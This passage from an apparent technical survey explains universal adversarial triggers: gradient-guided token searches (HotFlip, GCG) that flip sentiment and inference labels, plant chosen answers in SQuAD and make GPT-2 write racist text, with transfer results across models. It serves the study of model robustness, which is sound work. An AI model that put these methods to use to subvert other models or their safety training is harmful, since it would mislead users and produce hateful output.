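| garden | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.36 | – |
| film | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.24 | – |
| comedy | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.93 | – |

"Zoning" has the better estimate, but "tapping" does better in the real model, so the program keeps "tapping". The estimated ranking also differs between the three reviews, with "tapping" ahead for the first (−1.44 against −1.12) and "zoning" ahead for the other two. Averaging the gradients turns HotFlip's score for one text into a score for the whole batch.

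Step 2 takes one short multiplication per vocabulary token. Wallace and colleagues found that this step needed less computation than a single forward pass for all their models. The attack then runs the real model only on the shortlist. In their sentiment attack, with three positions, *k* = 20 and a beam width of one, that makes 60 candidate triggers per batch.

Lengthening the shortlist improved the results greatly, as expected with such noisy estimates. A wider beam did little or nothing for the attacks on classifiers but helped substantially on SQuAD. One likely reason is that the best word at each position around a planted answer depends more on the other words than it does in the classifier attacks.

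Wallace and colleagues also started the search from the token nearest the centre of all the embeddings and from several random sequences, and ended with similar losses. They infer that many different triggers would work about equally well.

### Stepping to the nearest word

Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, which moves the embedding a small step against the gradient and then picks the word nearest to the new point. They dropped this method because the linear estimate converged faster.

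The example shows how the nearest-word method can lose time. A step of 0.1 times the gradient leads from "the" to (0.01, 0.26), where the nearest word is still "the", so nothing changes. A step of 0.5 leads to (−0.35, 0.50), where the nearest word is "garden", with an estimate of only −0.36. The program reaches "zoning" only with a bigger step, such as 1. The linear estimate needs no step size and covers distant words from the start, although its errors grow with distance.

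Also in 2019, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed a nearest-word search in parallel, described in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They use the same objective for targeted attacks and reverse it for untargeted attacks to raise the loss for the correct label. Their program starts from random words, uses a step size of 1, and measures nearness by cosine similarity. In its basic form, it updates the words after each text instead of averaging over a batch.

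They attacked three recurrent networks trained on AG News. The first classifies a news item from the network's state after the last word, the second averages its outputs over all the words, and the third reads the item in both directions. The table gives each network's accuracy after an untargeted attack.

| Words added at the front | Last state | Average of outputs | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
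| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The abstract highlights a drop in accuracy from 93% to 50% with one word, but this occurred only in the first network. The word was "abandonware", and it reduced accuracy much less elsewhere in the item. With one word added, accuracy was 88.7% at the end and 92.0% in the middle. Three words were enough against all three networks. Because the four topics were of equal size, a classifier that called every item Science/Technology would get 25% accuracy, and the triggers pushed predictions toward that label.

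Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, so the damage comes from the choice of words. Targeted attacks toward the other topics were harder. Two words lowered accuracy to 28% when the target was Science/Technology, but only to 72% when it was Sports. Behjati and colleagues suggest that technical words are so rare in other kinds of news that one or two of them change the classifier's prediction.

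### Film reviews

For their sentiment attack, Wallace and colleagues used a recurrent network trained on SST. They searched for triggers on the development set and measured accuracy on the test set. They also excluded a list of sentiment words from the search, because otherwise it could put "amazing" in front of negative reviews.

The search for a trigger that makes positive reviews look negative returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger for making negative reviews look positive, "comedy comedy blutarsky", lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

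A second network used ELMo embeddings, which change with the surrounding words, so there was no fixed table of word embeddings to search. Wallace and colleagues therefore optimised the characters of a single four-character string. The string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" had a similar effect on negative ones.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the search with the published code but allowed sentiment words. They compared it with a random search, which samples words and keeps those that do best in the real model, a nearest-word search, and triggers they wrote themselves.

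| Method | Trigger for positive reviews | Accuracy | Trigger for negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 91.0% | – | 89.3% |
| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 9.3% |
| Random search | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% | captivates unforgettable sensual | 20.3% |
| Nearest word | not its forefront | 68.0% | above fascinates fascinating | 39.0% |
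| Made up | bad bad bad | 37.8% | positive positive | 47.2% |

On positive reviews, the random search came close to the gradient search, so much of the effect does not require a gradient when sentiment words are allowed. The nearest-word search did far worse on these reviews, though a different step size might have helped. "Bad bad bad" reduced accuracy to 37.8%, while "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced it to 29.1% in the original experiment. The networks differed, so the comparison is loose, but a program can evidently find neutral-looking words that do at least as much damage as obviously negative ones.

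Arockiaraj and colleagues then tried to make the triggers readable. They restricted the search to common part-of-speech patterns and penalized word sequences to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. One resulting trigger, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", reads as English but also openly criticizes the film.

They also used triggers for adversarial training. Over 100 rounds, their program searched for new triggers and retrained the classifier on reviews that contained them. Accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 82.5% to 83.9%. The retrained classifier still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong, as it would by guessing.

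### Sentence pairs

On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They attacked two networks at once, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), by averaging their gradients. Both networks compare the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. The table shows two of the five best words for each correct label.

| Correct label | Added word | Accuracy of ESIM | Accuracy of DA |
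|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| | sleeps | 4.6% | 14.8% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| | impress | 80.4% | 63.8% |

Adding a single word eliminated almost all correct answers on entailment pairs, and the wrong answers were predictable. With "nobody", DA labelled 99.4% of the entailment pairs as contradictions, and with "championship" it labelled 98.4% of them neutral. The result for "nobody" is less clear because adding a negative word could also change the correct label.

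The attack was much less effective on contradiction pairs, where the five best words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 for DA. When a word did change DA's prediction, the new label was mostly neutral. With "joyously", DA labelled 29% of the contradiction pairs neutral and only 0.03% entailment. No word made DA predict entailment often, perhaps because the networks rely on words that the premise and hypothesis share, and a fixed word cannot supply those for every pair.

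The rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues found the same pattern. The word "mars" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.1%, while the best word for contradiction pairs, again "joyously", lowered it from 79.5% to 59.5%. But effective words for the entailment pairs were also easy to find by other means. A random search found "sisters", which lowered accuracy to 0.6%, and the researchers themselves thought of "Except", which lowered it to 5.1%. The near-zero accuracies are therefore better evidence that these networks are fragile than that the search is good.

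A badly chosen trigger word can even improve the model's accuracy. Putting "spaghetti" in front of the hypothesis raised it from 79.5% to 89.7% on contradiction pairs.

### Planting an answer in SQuAD

Question answering is a harder test because the attack has to make the model choose one particular wrong answer from all the spans of text in the paragraph. Jia and Liang's AddAny only had to make the model miss the correct answer, and it could use different gibberish for each question. Wallace and colleagues looked for one sequence per question type that would make the model return an answer they had picked beforehand.

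The trigger contains the planted answer. For "why" questions, this was "to kill american people", a phrase that never occurs in SQuAD. The program keeps these words fixed and optimises only the words around them. The attacked model, BiDAF, predicts where the answer begins and ends in the paragraph, so the loss is the sum of the losses for the first and last words of the planted answer.

They searched for triggers on 2,000 examples held out from the training data, using *k* = 20 and a beam width of five. They then tested the triggers on the development set, placing them in front of each paragraph. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer matched the planted one exactly. The table compares the full trigger with the planted answer on its own.

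| Question type | Questions | Planted answer | Success, answer alone | Success, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | to kill american people | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | donald trump | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | january 2014 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | new york | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The full trigger for "why" questions was "why how ; known because : to kill american people ." The added words clearly matter, most of all for "why" questions, where the planted answer alone almost never worked. For "when" questions, the planted date alone succeeded more than a quarter of the time, so the search contributed less. The 31.6% figure for "why" questions is the least certain of the four, since it represents only 49 of 155 questions.

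An attacker can change the target answer without a new search. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "to kill american people" with "bomb in the classroom" and kept the other words the same, the success rate on "why" questions rose to 44.5%. Replacements for the other three question types, such as "los angeles" for "new york", succeeded between 41% and 49% of the time.

Their abstract gives a success rate of 72% for "why" questions, much higher than the 31.6% the search achieved on BiDAF, the model it attacked. The higher figure comes from a different model and a shorter trigger. In a second round of tuning, they removed tokens from the BiDAF "why" trigger and queried a version of the network with ELMo embeddings to find out which removals helped. The shortened trigger, "why how because to kill american people", succeeded on 72.9% of "why" questions with the ELMo version, compared with 49.7%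 for the full trigger. On the original BiDAF, removing a token always lowered the success rate.

### Triggers for later models

The models in these experiments predate BERT. Tsymboi and colleagues ran an untargeted version of the search on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their version needs no labelled data because it pushes the model away from its original predictions instead of from the correct labels. They also limited the vocabulary to tokens with English letters or digits.

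On film reviews from SST, a single token changed between 21% and 30% of the predictions, and triggers of up to six tokens changed about 50% in all three models. SST has roughly as many positive reviews as negative ones, so a trigger that made a model call every review negative would change only the predictions that had been positive, about half of the total. The observed 50% is therefore consistent with triggers that overrode the reviews almost completely. This would also explain why Tsymboi and colleagues saw little gain beyond five or six tokens.

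The search was much less effective on RTE, a small dataset that also tests inference between two sentences, where it changed only 9% to 11% of the predictions. This may be partly because the program had just 277 examples from which to learn a trigger.

Researchers have since applied the idea to models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that lead a model to wrong answers when added to any maths problem. One was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Their program used one language model to rewrite problems until another, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong. The researchers then reviewed the successful rewrites by hand and picked three additions that did not depend on the problem, so the procedure was only partly automatic.

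On 225 problems, the three additions raised the error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 from 1.5% to 4.5%. The 4.5% figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three misled the model, which gives the attack three chances per problem. Individually, one addition doubled the error rate, one multiplied it by 1.7 and one had no effect. The added sentences are far more natural than "zoning tapping fiennes" but far less effective.

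Stronger effects are still possible on current systems, even without gradients. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The attack makes random word edits to a suffix of at most 32 tokens and keeps those that most raise the average probability of the wrong answer over ten documents. This objective is close to that of Wallace and colleagues, but the search uses queries instead of the gradient. One suffix per dataset flipped the answer on an average of 43% of unseen documents, from 10% on AG News to 67% on patents, while a neutral note in the same place flipped none.

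## Why triggers work and when they carry over to other models

Putting "nobody" in front of an SNLI hypothesis changes models' answers on almost every entailment pair, whatever the pair is about, so the models must be reacting to the word itself. Wallace and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data, where crowdworkers had written all the hypotheses.

### Words that already go with a label

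Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had shown that these workers took shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often negated it or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats were common in contradictions, probably because so many photos showed dogs. For neutral hypotheses, workers added a detail or purpose missing from the caption. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of that label.

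Researchers call such patterns dataset artifacts, because they come from the way people made the dataset. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. ESIM and DA, the two networks that Wallace and colleagues attacked, correctly labelled 93% and 92% of the pairs that this classifier got right, but only 71% and 69% of those it got wrong.

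Both papers measure the link between a word and a label with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

The fraction compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 per label, and "nobody" occurs in 300 of them, 270 of which are labeled contradiction. Then the fraction is 0.009 / (0.01 × 0.333) = 2.7. The PMI is the natural logarithm of this, 0.99, and would be zero if the word and the label were unrelated.

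Rare words distort this measure. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, higher than that of "nobody". Both papers therefore add 100 to the count of every word with every label. "Nobody" now has 370 of its 600 counts in contradictions and scores 0.62, while the rare word has 101 of 301 and scores 0.01.

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by PMI with each label and checked where the triggers from their search ranked. All ten listed triggers for contradiction were in the top 3% for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten triggers for neutral were in the top 2%. The match was weaker for entailment, where only four of ten were in the top 2% and "conspicuous" ranked below three quarters of the vocabulary.

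They then tried the reverse, putting words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses without any search. DA's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The "tv" result is the best evidence of the three, because "tv" doesn't negate anything, whereas adding "no" might change the correct label. The networks had learned these associations from fairly few examples, since none of the five words most typical of contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses.

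Models trained on SNLI still pick up these patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues for contradiction in a model that sees only the hypothesis. The model's confidence averaged 0.84 with these cues and 0.58 with its cues for entailment.

### Why triggers rarely produce entailment

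PMI cannot be the whole explanation. "Least" and "near" rank almost as high for entailment as "nobody" does for contradiction, yet the search found no word that often made the networks predict entailment.

Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the networks rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis, which a fixed trigger cannot supply. The data would encourage this reliance, since Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A trigger usually reduces the overlap, because most premises do not contain it. This could also be why "spaghetti" made a network *more* accurate on contradiction pairs in the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues.

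The explanation is plausible, but Wallace and colleagues did not test it directly. A test could add words copied from each premise and check whether the predictions move toward entailment.

### The right kind of answer

SQuAD has no class labels, so Wallace and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between question type and the four words on either side of the correct answer. Some trigger words have high PMI with the question type they target. For "why" questions, "because" has the highest PMI of all words before the answer. But "how", which is part of a trigger for "who" questions, never occurs in the four words before a "who" answer.

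Triggers built from high-PMI words also worked poorly. For each question type, the researchers surrounded the planted answer with words chosen at random from the ten with the highest PMI, made 20 such triggers and kept the best. These triggers succeeded on 29.1% of "when" questions, compared with 28.6% for the planted date alone, and on none of the "why" questions. They helped noticeably only on "who" questions, where success rose from 13.8% to 25.5%, compared with 48.3% for the gradient search.

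In a second, more informative test, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of "why" questions.

When the question was cut to "when?", the network chose the planted date every time, even though many paragraphs contain other dates. This is not really a mistake, since the shortened question has no single correct answer. The network evidently selects a phrase of the right type in the right surroundings, and the trigger supplies both. With the full question, the trigger succeeded between a third and a half of the time, so the rest of the question often leads the network to the correct answer.

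### Taking the triggers apart

Wallace and colleagues also tested how a trigger's word order and position affect its success, using triggers optimised on two BiDAF networks at once. In one test they shuffled the words surrounding the planted answer ten times, and in another they moved the whole trigger from the front of the paragraph to the end. The table gives the success rates on BiDAF.

| Question type | Original trigger | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | At the end |
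|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

The "why" trigger depends on its exact word order, so containing words such as "because" is not enough to make it work. The other three triggers lose less of their effectiveness when their words are shuffled, and for each of them at least one new order worked almost as well as the original. The search therefore probably found just one of several orders that work.

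Moving the "why" trigger from the front to the end made it slightly more effective, so its success does not depend on coming first. The same move cut the success of the "who" and "when" triggers by more than half, perhaps because the search had only tried them at the front.

Removing any token lowers the trigger's success rate on BiDAF, so every token contributes to the attack on that network. The trigger still works when the planted answer is swapped, however, so the network is not just reacting to one phrase. The surrounding words seem to mark whatever they enclose as the answer.

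### Transfer between models trained on the same data

If triggers exploit patterns in a dataset, they should also work on other models trained on it, and results on SNLI support this. Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers on a network they had not used in the search, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings. The entailment triggers lowered its accuracy by an average of 90 points, compared with 89 for each of the two networks used in the search, DA and ESIM. On contradiction pairs it lost 19 points, more than either of the others. On neutral pairs it lost 64, about as much as DA but less than ESIM, which lost 81.

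Transfer was less reliable on SQuAD, where word associations explain less of why triggers work. Wallace and colleagues tested three models not used in the search: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that also reads characters. Each cell below gives three success rates in per cent: for the planted answer alone, for a trigger optimised on one BiDAF network, and for a trigger optimised on two BiDAF networks that differed only in the random seed used in training.

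| Question type | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 3.2 / 14.2 / 14.2 | 12.9 / 49.7 / 49.7 | 0.0 / 20.6 / 20.6 |
| Who | 14.5 / 21.9 / 28.9 | 1.0 / 4.2 / 7.3 | 10.4 / 15.4 / 33.5 |
| When | 19.2 / 20.8 / 25.1 | 26.5 / 31.4 / 24.8 | 7.7 / 18.0 / 18.4 |
| Where | 5.4 / 9.4 / 14.4 | 0.6 / 5.9 / 30.7 | 0.2 / 9.4 / 8.4 |

The first number in each cell matters because a planted answer can succeed without any trigger words. The "when" trigger made for another network succeeded on 20.8% of questions with QANet, but this is little evidence of transfer because the date alone succeeded on 19.2%.

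For "why" questions, the search on two networks returned the same trigger as before. For the other three types, it raised the average success rate on the unseen models from 15% to 21% and lowered it on the original BiDAF from 46% to 39%. This would be expected if adding the second network steers the search away from tokens that exploit quirks of the first. Most of the gain on the unseen models came from two cases, "where" questions with the ELMo version and "who" questions with the character version, and the success rate fell in two others.

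Some tokens that help a trigger on one model weaken it on another. Dropping tokens had improved the "why" trigger on the ELMo version, and it also improved the triggers for the other question types. Success rose from 30.7% to 51.3% on "where" questions, from 31.4% to 42.8% on "when" questions, and from 7.3% to 9.5% on "who" questions. These gains don't come from transfer alone, because the method required queries to the ELMo version, but an attacker who can make a few queries could do the same.

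### A geometric explanation

Dataset artifacts explain less about why triggers work on general language models, which do many tasks without training on a labelled dataset for each. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, proposed that a trigger works like a point in the space of the model's internal vectors. In their account, the search moves this point into the region where the target text lies, and the model then continues as if the trigger were meaningful text of that kind.

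They studied a trigger by Wallace and colleagues that makes GPT-2 write racist text. It consists of nonsense followed by a word for a racial group. They first altered the trigger itself:

- Deleting words from the left made racist output rarer, and the last word alone did not work.
- Of the 24 possible word orders, six produced coherent racist text, and five of those six kept the last word in place.
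- Replacing the last word with the name of another racial or national group still produced offensive text, but only 5 of 100 random English words did.

These results suggest that the meaning of the last word matters, but that it needs the nonsense in front of it.

To test the geometric idea, Subhash and colleagues compared ten groups of sentences, including the trigger and its variants, the text used to optimise it, other racist text, positive sentences about racial groups, and sentences about climate change. They averaged the vectors in GPT-2's final layer into one vector of 768 numbers per sentence, then compressed these with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The triggers lay closest to the two groups of racist text. This held for several measures of distance and for compressed vectors of up to 250 numbers.

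Two more triggers, one against vaccination and one for a flat Earth, lay near the texts used to optimise them. But they were also close to texts with the opposite view, and the model sometimes generated text supporting vaccination or rejecting a flat Earth. The position of these triggers seems to reflect their topic better than their opinion.

Subhash and colleagues warn that compression may give an incomplete picture. A trigger's closeness to racist text in the final layer also may not explain why it works. The model predicts the next token at that layer, so any input that leads to racist text might end up near racist text there.

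In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) chose the internal vectors first and then looked for inputs to match them. Adding the average difference between a model's activations on German and English texts to its activations makes the model answer in German. Akar searched for a suffix that would produce the same activations from the input alone, and the resulting suffix reproduced the effect almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence that a trigger can work by putting a model into a chosen internal state, although it does not show that ordinary triggers work this way. The suffixes also carried over to new prompts and, to varying degrees, to other models.

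### Transfer between newer language models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open chat models.

Measurements on ordinary tasks are also mixed. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) made a single suffix for five tasks, including sentiment, inference and paraphrase detection. Their search uses weighted mixtures of tokens, then replaces each mixture with one real token. They optimised the suffix on Qwen2-1.5B and tested it on two other small models, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama.

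A four-token suffix lowered accuracy more on Phi-1.5 than on the model it was made for. Sentiment accuracy fell by 17 points on Qwen2-1.5B, 29 on Phi-1.5 and 2 on TinyLlama. On paraphrase detection, the drops were 28, 45 and 41 points.

Much of the apparent transfer to Phi-1.5 may be a change in the model's default answer. Its accuracy fell from 73% to about 28% on paraphrase detection and from 57% to about 43% on inference. Both tasks have two labels, and each pair of figures adds up to roughly 100%, as would happen if the model gave every text one label before the attack and the other label afterwards. Suffixes of four, six and ten tokens also caused exactly the same drops on these tasks. When the prompt contained four solved examples, the paraphrase drop disappeared, although sentiment accuracy still fell by 24 points.

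*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) covers the same models and tasks but makes suffixes for each model in turn. The program samples suffixes, gradually shifting towards those that raise the model's loss. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the five tasks, in percentage points, for four-token suffixes.

| Suffix made for | On Qwen2-1.5B | On Phi-1.5 | On TinyLlama |
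|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 19 | 19 | 6 |
| Phi-1.5 | 13 | 19 | 0 |
| TinyLlama | 18 | 16 | 18 |

How well suffixes transfer between two models depends on the direction. Suffixes made for TinyLlama harmed the other two models almost as much as they harmed TinyLlama, but those made for Phi-1.5 had no effect on TinyLlama on average. For most of these averages, about half or more of the effect comes from paraphrase detection.

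Both papers also ran a version of Wallace and colleagues' trigger search on Qwen2-1.5B. Averaged over the same five tasks, accuracy fell by less than 2 points in one paper and by 13 in the other, so the outcome depends heavily on the implementation. Soor and colleagues say their version chooses the nearest tokens in embedding space, which resembles the nearest-word method that Wallace and colleagues dropped. Both versions also had to find one suffix for all five tasks instead of one for each target label. The smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that the original method fails on newer models.

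Triggers can also transfer to a stronger model, as when the irrelevant sentences that Rajeev and colleagues found with DeepSeek V3 also misled DeepSeek R1.

When one model handles many tasks, a suffix made for one task can also work on another. Liu and colleagues made suffixes for Jev on nine datasets and tried each suffix on the other eight, where Jev had to answer a different question. On average, a suffix changed the answer on 18% of the documents. But one suffix, made with a question about whether papers were on computer science, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, including one where Jev had to decide whether a news item was about sport.

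The attack bars words that name the subject of the question, so words tied to one dataset's topic cannot explain the suffixes' effect. Eight of the nine suffixes contain "no" or "false", and five ask whether the negative answer is accurate. The wording matters a great deal, since altered versions of the suffixes changed at most 4% of the answers. The weakness seems to lie in how Jev handles text about its own answer options, which would explain why a suffix can work on unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues tested the suffixes only on Jev, so it is unknown whether the same suffixes would fool a different model.

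## Making a language model produce a chosen kind of text

The attacks described so far try to change a label or the span of text that a model picks as its answer. A language model such as GPT-2 writes free text, so the attacker collects examples of the kind of text they want and searches for a trigger that makes the model more likely to write them. Wallace and colleagues did this with racist text as the target, using the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

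### Thirty sentences as a target

A good language model continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger can force the same sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for similar content and minimised this loss:

loss = average over target texts *y* and user texts *x* of Σ log(1 − *p*(*yᵢ* | *a*, *x*, *y₁* … *yᵢ₋₁*))

Here *a* is the trigger, *yᵢ* is the *i*-th token of a target text, and the sum runs over all the target's tokens. The loss falls when the model assigns these tokens a higher probability, given the trigger, the user's text and the earlier target tokens.

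This loss weights tokens differently from the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers this loss by 0.22 and the usual one by 0.18. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers this loss by only 0.01 and the usual one by 0.69. The search therefore gains most from tokens that are already fairly likely, which may suit an attacker who wants a kind of content rather than a particular rare word.

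Averaging over all racist texts and all possible user inputs is impossible, so Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as user inputs. They then found that thirty handwritten racist sentences, averaging about ten words, gave similar results with no user text. They don't explain why so few were enough. It is probably because the sentences differ in wording but share a subject and a hostile tone, so a six-token trigger can make all thirty more likely only by making that kind of text more likely.

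The search returned a six-token trigger. Wallace and colleagues read 100 samples generated with it and judged 98% to be racial or offensive, while 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. When they used only the trigger's last word, the name of a racial group, as the prompt, the figure was 2%. The trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they had not used in the search. That model's text was more fluent, and 58% of its outputs were explicitly racist. With samples of about 100, the 63% and 58% figures each have a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the difference does not show that the larger model was more resistant.

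The published samples mostly make sweeping, hostile claims about ethnic and religious groups. At least one is written as if by someone tired of racism, but is full of slurs. Passages like that may explain part of the gap between 98% and 63%.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Most later work uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023. Researchers have also used such searches to attack the safety training of chat models. The method is easiest to follow in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, where researchers look for text that strongly activates one chosen part of the network.

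Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, looked for prompts that activate single neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model. They extended GCG, but with their settings the basic method would run like this:

1. It starts from 12 random tokens and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation for every vocabulary entry at every position.
2. For each position, it shortlists the 512 tokens with the best gradient values.
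3. It makes 32 copies of the prompt. In each copy, it picks a position at random and replaces the token there with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 32 copies, keeps the one with the highest activation, and repeats the process from there, 300 times in all.

HotFlip's estimate also subtracts the derivative for the current token. GCG can leave this out because it is the same for every candidate at a position, so it does not change their ranking.

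The shortlists contain 12 × 512 = 6,144 possible swaps, of which the program tests 32 per round. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing every swap would take about 600,000 forward passes per round. Drawing swaps at random also lets the program test tokens further down the shortlist, which is useful because the estimates are so noisy.

| | HotFlip's beam search | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a text that should stay recognisable | any tokens, often random ones |
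| Use of the gradient | choosing the edits | shortlisting tokens for each position |
| Exact scoring | only of texts it has already chosen | of every sampled swap |
| Kept after each step | the several best partial solutions | the single best prompt |
| Limit | number of edits | number of rounds |

The first row explains much of the rest of the table. HotFlip can make only a few edits, so beam search helps it choose a good combination. GCG has no original text to preserve and can replace the same token dozens of times, so it can correct a bad choice later. The trigger search of Wallace and colleagues is in between, since it scores a shortlist exactly but works through the positions from left to right.

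GCG keeps only one prompt at a time, so it can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a word made of two tokens, where replacing either one alone leaves nonsense. They added regular restarts and kept eight prompts at a time, but 60 runs on the same neuron still ended with top activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2.

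*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, from earlier in 2023, presents a method that searches for the output as well as the prompt. The paper notes that the gradient is misleading for output tokens because it reflects how a token affects the ones after it but not how likely the model is to write that token. The method therefore computes this likelihood exactly, which takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary, and uses a linear estimate only for the effect on later tokens.

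### Readable prompts

GCG usually produces gibberish because, as *ContextBench* (2025) notes, nothing in it enforces fluency. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for text to which the model itself assigns low probability. They ran the method with eight penalty strengths side by side so that the user could choose between readable prompts and effective ones.

In one test, they looked for prompts that would make "dog" the model's most likely next word, and banned "dog" from the prompts. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", after which "dog" was about 2.6 times as likely as the next candidate. The most effective prompt made it about 100 times as likely, but was mostly word fragments and symbols.

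The searches also found inputs that are hard to find by scanning existing text. One neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." also responds to "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and very strongly to odd combinations such as "ie example, if".

Cardoso and colleagues found that adding the penalty to GCG lowered the activations, and people found the resulting prompts no easier to interpret. Their method, ADAPT, replaces GCG's arbitrary starting prompt with prompts built by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates between gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It also keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they do not all become variants of one solution.

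The methods were compared on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that ideally stands for one concept. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features, than the method of Thompson and colleagues on 79%, and than a search without gradients on 84%. GCG did better than the gradient-free search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which suggests that the two are worth combining. ADAPT can also target two features at once. For one that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet".

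### Aiming at an internal state

Akar used GCG to find the suffixes that made models answer in German. The program adds the steering vector (the average difference between German and English activations) and records the resulting activations at the fixed tokens between the user's text and the answer as its target. It then searches for a 20-token suffix that produces similar activations at the same tokens in four layers. Each search runs for 250 rounds and tests 512 candidates per round.

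For comparison, Akar ran ordinary GCG with a target text, the German for "Here is my answer in German:". Each method made one suffix for each of 30 prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, matching the activations produced German answers for 87% of prompts, compared with 37% for the target text. On Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 97% and 83%. Akar acknowledges that a different German sentence might have worked better as a target. Adding the steering vector directly to Gemma produced German answers for 90% of prompts, so the activation-matching suffixes came close to the most one could expect.

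A single suffix for all prompts was less reliable. After a search on 20 prompts, it produced German answers for 73% of 30 new prompts on Gemma 2 2B, 80% on Qwen3-1.7B and 97% on Llama 3.2 3B. When Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite the Gemma suffix as readable text halfway through the search, the success rate on Gemma 2 2B rose to 97%. The rewritten suffix also worked on all 30 prompts with the larger Gemma 2 9B, where the original had worked on one of 20.

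### Models that score text

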